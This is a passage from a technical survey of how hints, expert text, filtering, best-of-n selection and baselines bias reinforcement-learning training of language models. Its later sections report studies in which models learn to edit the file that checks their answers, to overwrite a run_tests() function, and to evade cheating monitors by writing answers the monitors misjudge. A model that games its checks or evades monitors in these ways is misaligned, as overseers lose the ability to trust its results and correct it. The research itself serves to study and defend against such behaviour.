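On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 51.0 percent with Guide-GRPO and 49.3 percent with GRPO. When the researchers allowed longer outputs, that model's averages were nearly the same (49.6 and 49.3 percent), but a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 56.3 percent with Guide-GRPO and 52.9 percent with GRPO.

Leaving the hint out of the denominator, which amounts to dropping it without correction, made training unstable. The evidence is reward curves, with no benchmark scores, so it is unknown how much this damaged the final model.

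Even with the correct denominator, training with PPO's clipping diverged after about 50 steps. It became stable only when the researchers removed the clipping. They argue that most hinted tokens have ratios below 1, which clipping then inflates. But under PPO's rule, a low ratio removes a token from the gradient only if its advantage is negative. Clipping would therefore discard much of the training signal from hinted failures while keeping the signal from successes, and this imbalance may be the actual cause of the instability.

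It is hard to say how much of Guide-GRPO's gain comes from the correction, because the method also reshapes the ratios to strengthen the signal from tokens that are unlikely without the hint. This reshaping brings back part of the bias that exact weights remove. The theory doesn't settle the question. Some parameters may affect the output only when there is a hint to read, so the gradient with the hint can't always be a positive multiple of the gradient without it for the same text, contrary to one of the lemmas.

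The choice of when to give hints had a much larger effect. The model averaged 51.0 percent when it got hints only after all its attempts had failed, and 50.5 when it got them whenever fewer than a quarter of its attempts succeeded. With hints in every attempt it averaged 41.0, not much above the 38.4 it had before training. All three cases used the correction, but when every attempt comes with a hint, the samples contain few of the mistakes the model makes alone, and reweighting cannot add the missing ones.

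*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to train a model that answers questions about images and can write Python code to crop, measure or mark them. When all eight of the model's attempts at a problem fail, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves it and condenses the solution into a hint that leaves out the answer. If Gemini also fails, *Beacon* skips the problem. Unlike Guide-GRPO, *Beacon* keeps the clipping, and it discards the failed group, so hinted attempts are compared only with each other.

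That second difference changes the advantages considerably. If four of eight hinted attempts succeed and the eight form their own group, each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If they are pooled with eight unaided failures, each success gets +1.73 and every failure, hinted or unaided, gets −0.58. Beacon trained without the divergence that Nath and colleagues saw, and its separate groups may be one reason.

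Hints produced a usable mix of results in about 40 percent of the groups that had failed completely. They raised Beacon's average accuracy on 13 benchmarks from 57.75 to 58.98 percent. Without Beacon's reward for using tools only when necessary, the gain was smaller, from 57.10 to 57.62 percent. These comparisons test the hints and the correction together, so they don't show whether the ratio itself helps.

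### Expert text with a recorded probability of 1

If an expert wrote the solution, the training code usually has no probability to use as the denominator of the ratio, because the expert may be a person or a model that splits text into different tokens. LUFFY, a method from *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), groups a stronger model's solution with the policy's own attempts and sets the old probability of every expert token to 1. The ratio for each expert token is then the policy's own probability.

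This is partly justified, because a sampler that always returns the same text gives it probability 1, and weighting the text by π(y) yields exactly its term in the sum for ∇J. But π(y) is the probability of the whole text. If the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, a 1,000-token solution gets a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁶ and has almost no effect. Weighting each token separately gives every token a weight of 0.9, so the expert's solution influences training, but the result is no longer an estimate of the policy gradient.

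Token weights also shrink the learning signal from surprising steps, which are what the expert has to teach. A step with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.01, while text the policy would have written anyway gets a weight near 1. LUFFY therefore replaces the ratio π with π/(π + 0.1), which makes the weight on the gradient of log π equal to 0.1π/(π + 0.1)². That weight is 0.09 at a probability of 0.9, 0.25 at 0.1 and 0.08 at 0.01, so a very surprising token counts about as much as an obvious one.

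Three later papers compare LUFFY with ordinary on-policy training: *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), *ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) and *Thinking Seeds* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2026). The table shows average accuracy in percent on each paper's benchmarks.

| Tests by | Model and task | On-policy | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
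| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 39.9 | 40.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning about images | 56.5 | 44.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 48.3 | 46.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | 53.8 | 48.5 |

All three papers propose competing methods, and their settings may not suit LUFFY. Still, the gains are small and some of the losses are large. In the image experiments, several of the competing methods crashed, and the researchers report the last checkpoint before the crash. They point to the length of the expert solutions, which average 3,100 tokens, compared with a few hundred in the data that earlier methods typically used. GHPO, which keeps the expert text in the prompt as part of the question, had a similar pattern, with 53.5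 percent on mathematics and 51.8 percent on images.

ADHint uses only the beginning of an expert solution as a hint, and the policy writes the rest. It treats the hint's tokens as LUFFY does. Its ablations don't compare that convention with any alternative, but they do show how the rest of the update has to change to make expert text useful. When Zhang and colleagues pooled hinted and unaided attempts in one group, the reward of the hinted attempts kept rising while that of the unaided ones collapsed, as the model learned to complete solutions that someone else had begun.

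To prevent this, ADHint multiplies the advantage of a success by the average reward of the whole group divided by the average reward of attempts of the same kind, hinted or unaided. It multiplies the advantage of a failure by the inverse of this ratio. In the group with seven unaided failures and one hinted success, the success's advantage falls from +2.65 to +0.33, an eighth of its original size, and the failures' advantages change from −0.38 to zero. The hinted attempt is then the only one that influences the model.

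ADHint has two further safeguards. If a hinted attempt fails, ADHint doesn't update the policy on the hint's tokens, since the expert's part was presumably correct. It also gives hint tokens less weight if the policy is much more or much less certain about them than about its own continuation. The next table gives the results for images.

| Version | One answer per question | Average of eight answers |
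|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.5 | 57.2 |
| ADHint | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| Without rescaled advantages | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Without masking hints in failed attempts | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Without the certainty weighting | 57.0 | 55.9 |

Weighting by certainty matters most. Without it, the average score over eight answers falls below GRPO's, so expert text can do more harm than good even with the other safeguards in place.

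*Thinking Seeds* does not train on the borrowed text, so it avoids the question of what to put in the denominator. The borrowed text is the first part of an attempt that the same model wrote a few steps earlier in training, and the current model continues from there. On LiveCodeBench-v6, a set of programming problems, accuracy was 48.58 percent with on-policy training, 50.20 when the loss included the borrowed part with correct token ratios, and 52.19 when a mask excluded it. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to a limit of token ratios, which correct the choice of a token but not the text before it. With the mask, the loss includes only tokens that the current model chose.

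In *InT*, by contrast, leaving the correct beginning out of the loss sharply reduced accuracy. The two results are compatible. In *Thinking Seeds*, the model recently wrote the borrowed text itself and also regularly trains on its own complete attempts, so it can still produce similar beginnings. If an expert wrote the beginning and the loss excludes it, the model may learn to continue from beginnings that it never produces itself.

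### How much help to give

Wang and colleagues' method, HINT, replaces partial solutions with abstract advice about strategy. The model receives this advice only after all its unaided attempts have failed, and the update uses the question without the advice. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 42.1 percent with abstract hints, compared with 39.9 percent for both GRPO and BREAD, which reveals part of the solution. On the hardest problems in one benchmark, the complete HINT method scored 66.4 percent, while GRPO and BREAD both scored 58.2.

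The researchers attribute the advantage to how well the guidance fits the policy, which they measure as affinity. To compute it, they take the share of the update, weighted by the size of the advantages, that comes from tokens whose log-ratio is within a limit δ, and multiply it by exp(−2u/δ), where u is the spread of those log-ratios. With δ = 0.2 and a spread of 0.05, a share of 0.9 gives an affinity of 0.55 and a share of 0.2 gives 0.12. With partial solutions as hints, the share dropped to about 0.2. Training reward rose quickly under these hints while test accuracy stalled, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the problem.

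However, the measure has a weakness. In the paper's formulas, the numerator and denominator of the ratio both use the question without the hint. If the code follows these formulas, every hinted sample starts with a ratio of 1, and high affinity shows that the policy has changed little since sampling, not that the hint suited it. The benchmark results are better evidence for abstract hints, which added 2.2 points. HINT also uses affinity to reduce the weight of unstable groups, which added 0.8 points. By the same formulas, HINT drops the hint without correction. Doing so made Guide-GRPO unstable, but it may be safer when the hint changes the text only a little.

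Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, measure fit without an importance ratio. The policy continues from the first part of a reference solution. If the result is correct, it becomes training data, and otherwise the reference does. The target for comparison is the distribution of correct solutions that the policy would write alone. Let S be the surprisal of the rest of the reference, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability under the policy, and let d be the probability that the policy finishes correctly in a different way. The KL divergence from the training data to the target is then

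constant − d·S + (1 − d) log(1 − d)

The absolute value of the last term is at most 1/e (about 0.37), so in practice the best place to hand over is where d·S is largest. Suppose the whole reference has a surprisal of 100.

| Part of the reference revealed | S | d | d·S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Medium | 50 | 0.40 | 20 |
| Long | 10 | 0.90 | 9 |

The policy succeeds most often with the long prefix, but almost all of the text then comes from the reference. With the short prefix, the policy writes the most but seldom succeeds. The medium prefix has the largest product because the policy succeeds fairly often and still has half of the surprisal left to replace. A developer who aimed only to raise the success rate of hinted attempts would reveal too much of the reference.

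Estimating d for every prefix of every problem would take too many attempts, so the method learns one set of preferences for how much surprisal to leave and shares it across problems. Of the methods compared, it solved the largest share of problems at least once in 12 attempts, 67.3 percent with Qwen3-4B and 70.0 percent with Qwen3-8B, but its average accuracy per attempt was slightly below the best competitor's. Moderate help also worked best in ADHint's experiments, where accuracy was 58.6 percent when hints were limited to 20 percent of the expert solution, 58.0 percent with a 40 percent limit, and 56.2 percent with a 60 percent limit.

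### When the hint contains the answer

A hint that gives away the answer can confound the credit for single steps, because knowing the answer makes some steps work that would otherwise probably fail. Like the developer's note about century years, it doesn't confound the reward for the finished solution.

Suppose a hinted solution contains the line "try x = 17", and 17 is the answer in the hint. The model writes this line with probability 0.9 if it sees the hint and 0.01 if it doesn't. If the hint is dropped for training without any correction, the lucky guess is rewarded as much as any real reasoning in the solution. An importance ratio gives the guess a weight of 0.01/0.9, or about 0.01, while a step that is equally likely with and without the hint keeps a weight of 1. This is perhaps the best argument for the correction, since it filters out guesses that only the answer could justify. It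 is also a reason not to reshape the ratios to strengthen unlikely tokens, because some of those tokens are such guesses.

Researchers trained models on this kind of text well before GRPO existed. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning, then fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the right answer. For problems it got wrong, they put the answer in the prompt and asked for reasoning that led to it, which they called rationalization. If the new reasoning reached the answer, they added it to the training data without the hint, as if the model had found it alone. Rationalization raised accuracy on a test of common-sense questions from 68.8 to 72.5 percent, but made almost no difference on grade-school mathematics (10.1 percent without it, 10.7 with it). Checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish a sound derivation from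 one written backwards from the result.

In 2026, several groups turned to *self-distillation*, in which the model writes an attempt without seeing the solution. A copy of the model that does see the solution then reads the attempt and gives, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the model's probabilities toward those of the copy. The samples come from the policy itself, as in DAgger, so the sampler needs no correction. The privileged information is in the training target rather than the samples.

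Evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which gives the informed copy feedback on the attempt, reports shorter answers and higher accuracy than reinforcement learning baselines on science questions, tool use and programming. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also found shorter answers, but accuracy in mathematics sometimes fell. It attributes the drop to fewer expressions of doubt, such as remarks that a step may be wrong and needs checking. This effect was stronger when the informed copy saw more of the solution, and most harmful on problems unlike those in training.

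A small calculation suggests how both results can be true. Suppose the informed copy checks 5 percent of right steps and 90 percent of wrong ones. The model can't tell the two apart, so it can do no better than match the copy's average rate. If 70 percent of its steps are right, it learns to check 31 percent of them, which is sensible. If it trains on a narrow set of problems where 95 percent of its steps are right, it learns to check only 9 percent. That saves effort on similar problems, but the model will keep the habit on harder ones, where it makes more mistakes.

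The model matches the average only if the loss is based on the KL divergence from the copy to the model. With the divergence in the other direction, the rate in the first case settles at 20 percent instead of 31, so the model loses some of its doubt even on well-chosen problems. Shorter reasoning is therefore not a reliable sign of better reasoning, and a developer would have to check accuracy on unfamiliar problems to know whether the reasoning has improved.

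### Search results and forced endings

When a model calls a search engine, the software inserts the results into the attempt and the model continues from there. The results aren't meant to teach the model anything, since it will never have to write them itself. In the derivation of REINFORCE, they are part of the environment, whose terms have a gradient of zero. Masking the loss on the inserted tokens has exactly that effect. Unlike a mask on a hint or an expert's solution, this mask needs no further correction.

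Without the mask, the update after a correct answer also makes the retrieved text more likely, as if the model had written it. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven sets of questions. The average share of correct answers was 43.1 percent with the mask and 34.3 percent without it. In *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), where a language model simulates the search engine during training, the averages were 36.07 percent with the mask and 34.53 percent without it. The gap may be smaller because text from another language model is probably closer to what the policy would write, so training on it disturbs the policy less.

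It is less clear whether a response with a forced ending counts as the model's own. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) introduces JET, a method for teaching models not to think longer than they need to. JET cuts some attempts short and adds a phrase that makes the model give its final answer. The argument for treating the result as the model's own is that the model wrote the reasoning before the cut and the added phrase is short.

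Even a short phrase can move the sampler far from the policy, so its length is the wrong measure of the script's effect. A phrase of 20 tokens makes up 1 percent of a 2,000-token attempt, but if the script uses it to cut off half of all attempts at points where the model would almost never stop, the total variation distance between sampler and policy is about one half. Most of the update's effect on the phrase falls on its first word, which marks the decision to stop thinking, the only thing the script has changed. Once the model has begun the phrase, the remaining words are nearly certain, so their gradients are close to zero.

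The direction of the push depends on the reward. Suppose the attempts that were cut short succeed 60 percent of the time and the others 80 percent. With the average reward of 0.7 as the baseline, the expected push on the first word of the phrase is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.05, so the model learns to avoid stopping early. If the developer adds a bonus that makes a short correct answer worth 1.5, the average reward of the attempts that were cut short rises to 0.9 and the push becomes 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.85) = +0.025. JET does reward short correct answers, so the bias works in the intended direction. If a developer used the same phrase only to save computing time, without such a bonus, it would train the model to think for longer.

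Masking the phrase would remove this push in both cases. The reward would then affect only the reasoning before the cut and the answer after it. The model could therefore learn to reach a usable result early, but it would get no direct training in when to stop.

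## Filtering and best-of-n selection

Training on filtered samples optimizes an objective of its own, which we can derive with a short calculation. This is easy to miss because a filter, unlike a hint, an edit or a forced ending, doesn't change the text of any attempt, so filtering can look like harmless cleaning.

### What training on kept samples teaches

If a filter keeps attempt y with probability k(y), the sampler is μ(y) = π(y)k(y)/Z, where Z = Σ π(y)k(y) is the model's probability of passing the filter. The average log-probability gradient over the kept attempts is then

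Σ μ(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ k(y) ∇π(y) / Z = ∇Z / Z = ∇log Z

Raising the log-probability of the samples a filter keeps is the same as raising the log-probability that a sample passes the filter. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this for filters that keep correct answers in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same result.

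The derivation holds even if the filter doesn't measure correctness. A filter that discards long answers teaches the model to be brief, and one that discards refusals teaches it to comply. If several filters run in a row, the model learns to pass all of them. Suppose a fifth of the leap-year patches pass the tests, and half of those also meet a length limit. Then log Z is log 0.2 + log 0.5, and doubling either rate raises it by the same amount. The update therefore pushes the model to meet the length limit as strongly as it pushes it to pass the tests, even if the developer added the limit only to save memory.

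The identity holds only if the policy itself generates the attempts, under the same prompt that the update uses. Otherwise the model may learn the behaviour the filter removes, as happened in experiments with hidden instructions.

Because ∇log Z equals ∇Z/Z, filtering gives extra weight to prompts whose samples rarely pass. The table compares this weight with those of other methods at four success rates. The GRPO row assumes large groups.

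| Method | 1% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Average over successes in 16 attempts | 14.9 | 4.9 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Average over successes, unlimited attempts | 100 | 5 | 2 | 1.1 |

With 16 attempts, the weight at a 1 percent success rate is far below 100, because most groups contain no successes and so contribute nothing. *SERA* (2026) therefore gives more attempts to harder prompts. The extra weight also disappears if the script pools all kept attempts. A prompt with a 1 percent success rate then supplies a fiftieth as many samples as one with a 50 percent rate, which cancels the factor 1/Z. The result is REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline.

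Researchers disagree about whether these weights matter. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain success rate. With a single question, both lead to the same policy, and a flexible enough model would end up answering every question correctly under either. But *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found a practical difference. Its method averages over the successes and subtracts the average over all attempts to reduce noise. On four mathematics benchmarks, two Qwen3 models trained this way matched or beat GRPO and needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts for the same chance of producing at least one correct answer. In a small test on grade-school problems, the method improved more slowly at first but ended higher.

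### When the check is wrong

Keeping the same number of passing attempts for each problem gives extra weight to the problems on which a pass is most likely to be false. Suppose the model passes the tests without solving the problem in 1 percent of its attempts at any problem. False passes make up about 5 percent of the kept attempts on a problem that it actually solves 20 percent of the time, but 91 percent on a problem that it solves 0.1 percent of the time. Both problems still contribute equally to the training data.

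In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how much damage a few false passes can do. In their task, a model combines given numbers to reach a target, but can also edit the file that checks the result. They collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. In about 1.2 percent of those, o4-mini had cheated.

Without this data, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained the others on the filtered solutions before reinforcement learning. The models still almost never cheated after this first stage, so a test at that point would have found little. But most of the larger ones began exploiting the check within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eventually cheated in 96 percent of its answers. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. The filter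 identity doesn't strictly apply here because the samples came from another model, but the filter did keep every solution that passed the check.

### The distribution of the winner

Under best-of-n, whether an attempt survives depends on its competitors. Suppose no two different answers have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single attempt scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner is y if all n attempts score at most as high as y but not all of them score lower, so

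μ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use this distribution to bound how far selection moves the sampler from the policy:

KL(μ‖π) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The right-hand side, log n − (n − 1)/n, is about 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It comes from the case where every individual answer is very unlikely. The fraction u of the model's answers that score below a given answer is then uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives the formula. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which earlier papers often treated as exact, is only an upper bound and sometimes a loose one. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence never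 exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that a pass/fail checker violates the assumption of distinct scores, but the divergence is easy to calculate directly in this case. If 20 percent of attempts pass, the attempt selected from four passes 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, of the time. If the script breaks ties at random, each passing patch becomes about three times as likely as before and each failing one about half as likely. The divergence is 0.37 nats, slightly more than half the bound.

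Suppose the model learns this distribution fully, so that it passes 59 percent of the time on its own, and the script again selects the best of four. The winner then passes with probability 1 − 0.41⁴, or 97 percent. This is the same as selecting the best of 16 attempts from the original model. After a third round, equivalent to best-of-64, fewer than one winner in a million would fail.

### Diversity and rare errors

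With a pass/fail checker and random tie-breaking, selection doesn't change the proportions among the passing attempts, but a scorer that ranks every attempt changes them. Even a tiny difference in score is enough, because only the order of the scores matters. Suppose a model writes ten correct patches equally often and the scorer rates one of them slightly higher than the rest. That patch's share rises from 10 to 34 percent with best-of-4 and to 81 percent after a second round. In their model of repeated selection, Ferbach and colleagues proved that the variance of the reward shrinks to zero as its average rises.

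Training on the selected samples can reduce diversity even when selection doesn't. Suppose a model generates one passing patch with probability 0.15 and another with probability 0.05, and everything else it generates fails. Selection keeps the ratio of the two patches at 3 to 1, and so would a model that matched the distribution of the kept samples exactly. But if a softmax policy takes many small steps, each on fresh samples, the more common patch gains more at every step. By the time the model passes 90 percent of the time, the ratio is about 12 to 1. Ordinary REINFORCE has the same effect, since with one prompt its gradient points in the same direction. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO can do this even when all correct answers start out equally likely. One answer appears more often in a batch by chance, and training amplifies the difference until that answer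 displaces the others.

Repeated selection also amplifies rare scoring errors. Suppose one attempt in a thousand triggers a bug that gives it the highest possible score.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | Share of winners that trigger the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 256 | 23% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 64% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 98% |

A developer who inspected a hundred winners after each of the first two rounds would probably find one or two cases at most.

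Whether this makes best-of-n a poor method depends on how one measures success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that earlier theory judged it by expected true reward and found it suboptimal and vulnerable to such errors. They prove that, with a well-chosen n and reasonably good models, it is optimal when judged by how often its output beats a competing one.

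### Learning from winners on purpose

Best-of-n takes a lot of compute for users to run, so developers sometimes train a model to produce the kind of answer best-of-n would select in a single attempt. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) does this by matching the model's output distribution to the best-of-n distribution. It shows that the best-of-n distribution is also the solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The penalty's weight is 1/(n − 1), and the reward is approximately the logarithm of an answer's quantile, the share of the original model's answers that it equals or beats. Because of the logarithm, moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises the reward as much as moving from the 10th to the 100th, so best-of-n mainly teaches a model to avoid bad answers.

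BOND combines two losses, each computed on the kind of sample it requires. The first raises the log-probability of winners, which makes the policy cover everything that selection might return. The second is a policy gradient on the model's ordinary, unselected answers, with the reward quantile as the reward. It concentrates the policy on the most likely winners. In a summarization test with n = 8, weighting the two losses equally brought the policy close to the best-of-n distribution on both measures of divergence. It also reached about the same reward quantiles as the policy gradient alone, while training on winners alone lagged behind.

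A large n requires more computation and makes the method more sensitive to errors in the estimated quantiles, and eventually the model learns to exploit the scorer. BOND's practical version therefore uses a small n, such as 2, and repeatedly replaces the original model with the current one. Sessa and colleagues report that Gemma models trained this way outperformed those trained with other reinforcement learning methods. However, m rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to best-of-nᵐ, so training for longer strengthens the selection and brings the model closer to the point where the scorer's errors dominate.

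*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites Faster WIND, a method for speeding up repeated distillation. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) trains for the highest reward among k attempts and corrects for off-policy samples. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts distillation with methods that keep best-of-n selection in the deployed system. A model trained by such a method learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, because the selection step can discard the failures.

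### Learning from winners by mistake

A script might instead draw four attempts for each of the eight samples in a group, keep the best of each four, and pass those eight to GRPO as if they were ordinary samples. If 20 percent of attempts succeed, each selected attempt has a 59 percent chance of passing, and the expected push toward passing patches is 0.59 × 0.41, or 0.24, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The mistake seems to help, since ordinary samples would give 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

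Later in training, best-of-four selection nearly stops the model from learning. Once the model passes 80 percent of the time, the best of four attempts passes 99.84 percent of the time. About 99 percent of groups then contain no failure and produce no update, compared with 17 percent of groups sampled without selection. The logged reward is almost perfect, even though the model still fails one in five attempts without selection.

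Importance weights could correct the mistake only if the code accounted for the selection. At the start, a passing winner would need a weight of 0.2/0.59, or 0.34, and a failing one 0.8/0.41, or 1.95. Keeping all the attempts is simpler, since the script has already generated and scored them. If training on all of them takes too much compute, *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) proposes keeping both the highest and the lowest scorers. With pass/fail rewards and enough attempts of each kind, half of those kept would be successes and half failures.

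### Dropping samples before or after the baseline

A developer who discards some attempts from a group also has to decide whether they still count toward the group's average. The choice matters most when many attempts hit a length limit before giving an answer. Let s be the share of attempts that finish and q the accuracy of those that do, so that overall accuracy is s·q. If the training code discards the unfinished attempts and subtracts a baseline b from the rewards of the others, the filter identity gives the expected update for a large group:

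s∇q + (q − b)∇s

This leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The ∇q term makes finished answers more accurate, and the ∇s term makes the model finish more often. If the code computes the average before dropping the unfinished attempts, b equals s·q. If it drops them first, b equals q and the ∇s term vanishes. The last column of the table assumes that 60 percent of attempts finish and half of those are correct.

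| Treatment of unfinished attempts | Expected update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | s∇q + q∇s | 0.6∇q + 0.5∇s |
| Drop them after computing the baseline | s∇q + q(1 − s)∇s | 0.6∇q + 0.2∇s |
| Drop them before computing the baseline | s∇q | 0.6∇q |

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, compared all three. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In a similar run, that limit cut off roughly 40 percent of answers at the start. When they dropped unfinished answers before computing the baseline, the finished answers became more accurate, but more and more answers hit the limit and overall training accuracy fell. The researchers call this a form of reward hacking. One possible reason is that the formula gives a wrong answer a negative advantage and an unfinished one zero,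 so the model does better on a hard problem by not finishing.

When unfinished answers counted as failures, the model first learned to finish its answers. Overall accuracy rose during the first 100 steps, although the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply. Dropping unfinished answers after computing the baseline gave results in between, as the formula predicts. All three models were equally accurate with a 32,000-token limit at test time, so dropping unfinished answers brought no lasting benefit. Counting them as failures also made answers much shorter, and He and colleagues did this for their final models.

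*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reached a different conclusion. Masking the loss on unfinished answers raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 36. The results may differ because DAPO allowed 20,480 tokens, so cut-off answers were probably rarer. DAPO later added a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the limit, which restores some of the pressure to finish.

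### Groups with identical rewards

DAPO uses another filter, called dynamic sampling, which drops every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Adding it as the last of several changes raised the AIME score from 42 to 50.

GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero when the whole group receives the same reward, so dropping these groups and refilling the batch makes the expected update larger and less noisy without changing its direction. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter biases training toward problems of medium difficulty. With 16 answers per group, a prompt with a success rate of 1 percent passes the filter only 15 percent of the time. But the other 85 percent of its groups would have contributed nothing to the update without the filter, so the bias comes from subtracting the group's average reward.

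At a success rate of 1 percent, a wrong answer's average advantage is about seven times as large in the kept groups as in all groups, but the kept groups contain only a seventh of the wrong answers. The total push against wrong answers therefore stays the same relative to the push toward right ones, despite the related concern in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) that the filter strengthens the penalty on wrong answers far more than the reward for right ones.

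The filter changes the direction of the update if the loss has other terms, such as a KL penalty or a bonus for varied output. He and colleagues drop groups with zero advantage because these groups still contribute to the other terms, giving those terms more relative weight.

A different procedure would be to keep drawing answers to the same prompt until at least one succeeds and at least one fails. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers on average, where p is the success rate. That is 3 answers when p is 50 percent and 100 when p is 1 percent.

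The evidence for dynamic sampling is mixed. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), it limited further gains after accuracy peaked around step 75. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only worse ones, but this can't be the explanation because DAPO's filter removes whole groups.

### Screening out cheating or penalizing it

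Developers can also use a monitor to flag attempts that look like cheating, and the training code then either discards those attempts or lowers their reward. If the code discards them before computing the baseline, the formula for unfinished answers applies, with s now the share of attempts that the monitor doesn't flag. The term with ∇s is missing, so the update doesn't directly push the model to avoid being flagged.

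An imperfect monitor makes this worse. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains ten cheats, one honest success and five failures, and the monitor misses one of the cheats. Removing the nine flagged cheats leaves seven attempts with an average reward of 2/7, so the missed cheat gets an advantage of +0.71, the same as the honest success. If the flagged cheats instead stay in the group with zero reward, the average is 0.125. The missed cheat then gets +0.875, but the flagged ones get −0.125 each, so the ten cheats together get −0.25.

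A 2025 benchmark compared the two approaches on LeetCode programming problems. The prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(), and a loophole let the model, Qwen3-4B, replace that function with its own. Before training, the model replaced the function or tried to in only 0.09 percent of answers. When trained without any countermeasure, it discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps and by the end exploited it in 79 percent of test answers.

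The benchmark used several monitors, with three runs for each combination of monitor and countermeasure. One monitor had the true labels, and two others had labels with random errors that made them 90 and 70 percent accurate. The realistic monitors were a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a judge (Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the answers). The penalty for a flagged answer equalled the reward for a correct one.

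With true labels, the final cheating rate was about 0 percent with penalties and 0.9 percent with screening, and both kinds of model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Screening removed every successful cheat, but some cheating remained because correct answers that also replaced the test function stayed in the data, and the habit of replacing it grew. With the probe, the model learned to cheat in one of three screened runs and in no penalized run. With the judge, it learned to cheat in two of three screened runs. Across all monitors, cheating exceeded 20 percent in four screened runs and one penalized run. At the same monitor accuracy, however, screened models solved about 2 percentage points more problems than penalized ones, probably because a false alarm in screening removes a good answer instead of teaching the model to avoid it.

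The penalized run that failed used a monitor with 90 percent accuracy and too small a penalty. A caught cheat earned a reward of 0.5 for correct formatting and an uncaught one earned 3.5, for an average of 0.8. An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so on problems the model couldn't solve, cheating still earned more on average. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have increased the reward lost to each false alarm.

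Three runs per setting is a small sample, and penalties worked less well in a larger follow-up. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each setting ten times and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. Most runs with a simple probe or judge penalty still learned to cheat, partly because the models learned to write answers that the monitors misjudged. Interventions that gave the model more information about what the monitor flags suppressed cheating better, but models also learned to evade them more often. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were 70 or 90 percent accurate worked at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn, so a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work.

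## Behaviour learned from samples written under a hidden instruction

Training can make a model cheat more even when none of the training samples contain cheating. This can happen when a developer collects attempts under a prompt that encourages cheating, removes every attempt that cheats, and then trains the model on the rest without the prompt. Normally, training on filtered attempts favours the behaviour that the filter keeps.

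### Honest solutions from a dishonest prompt

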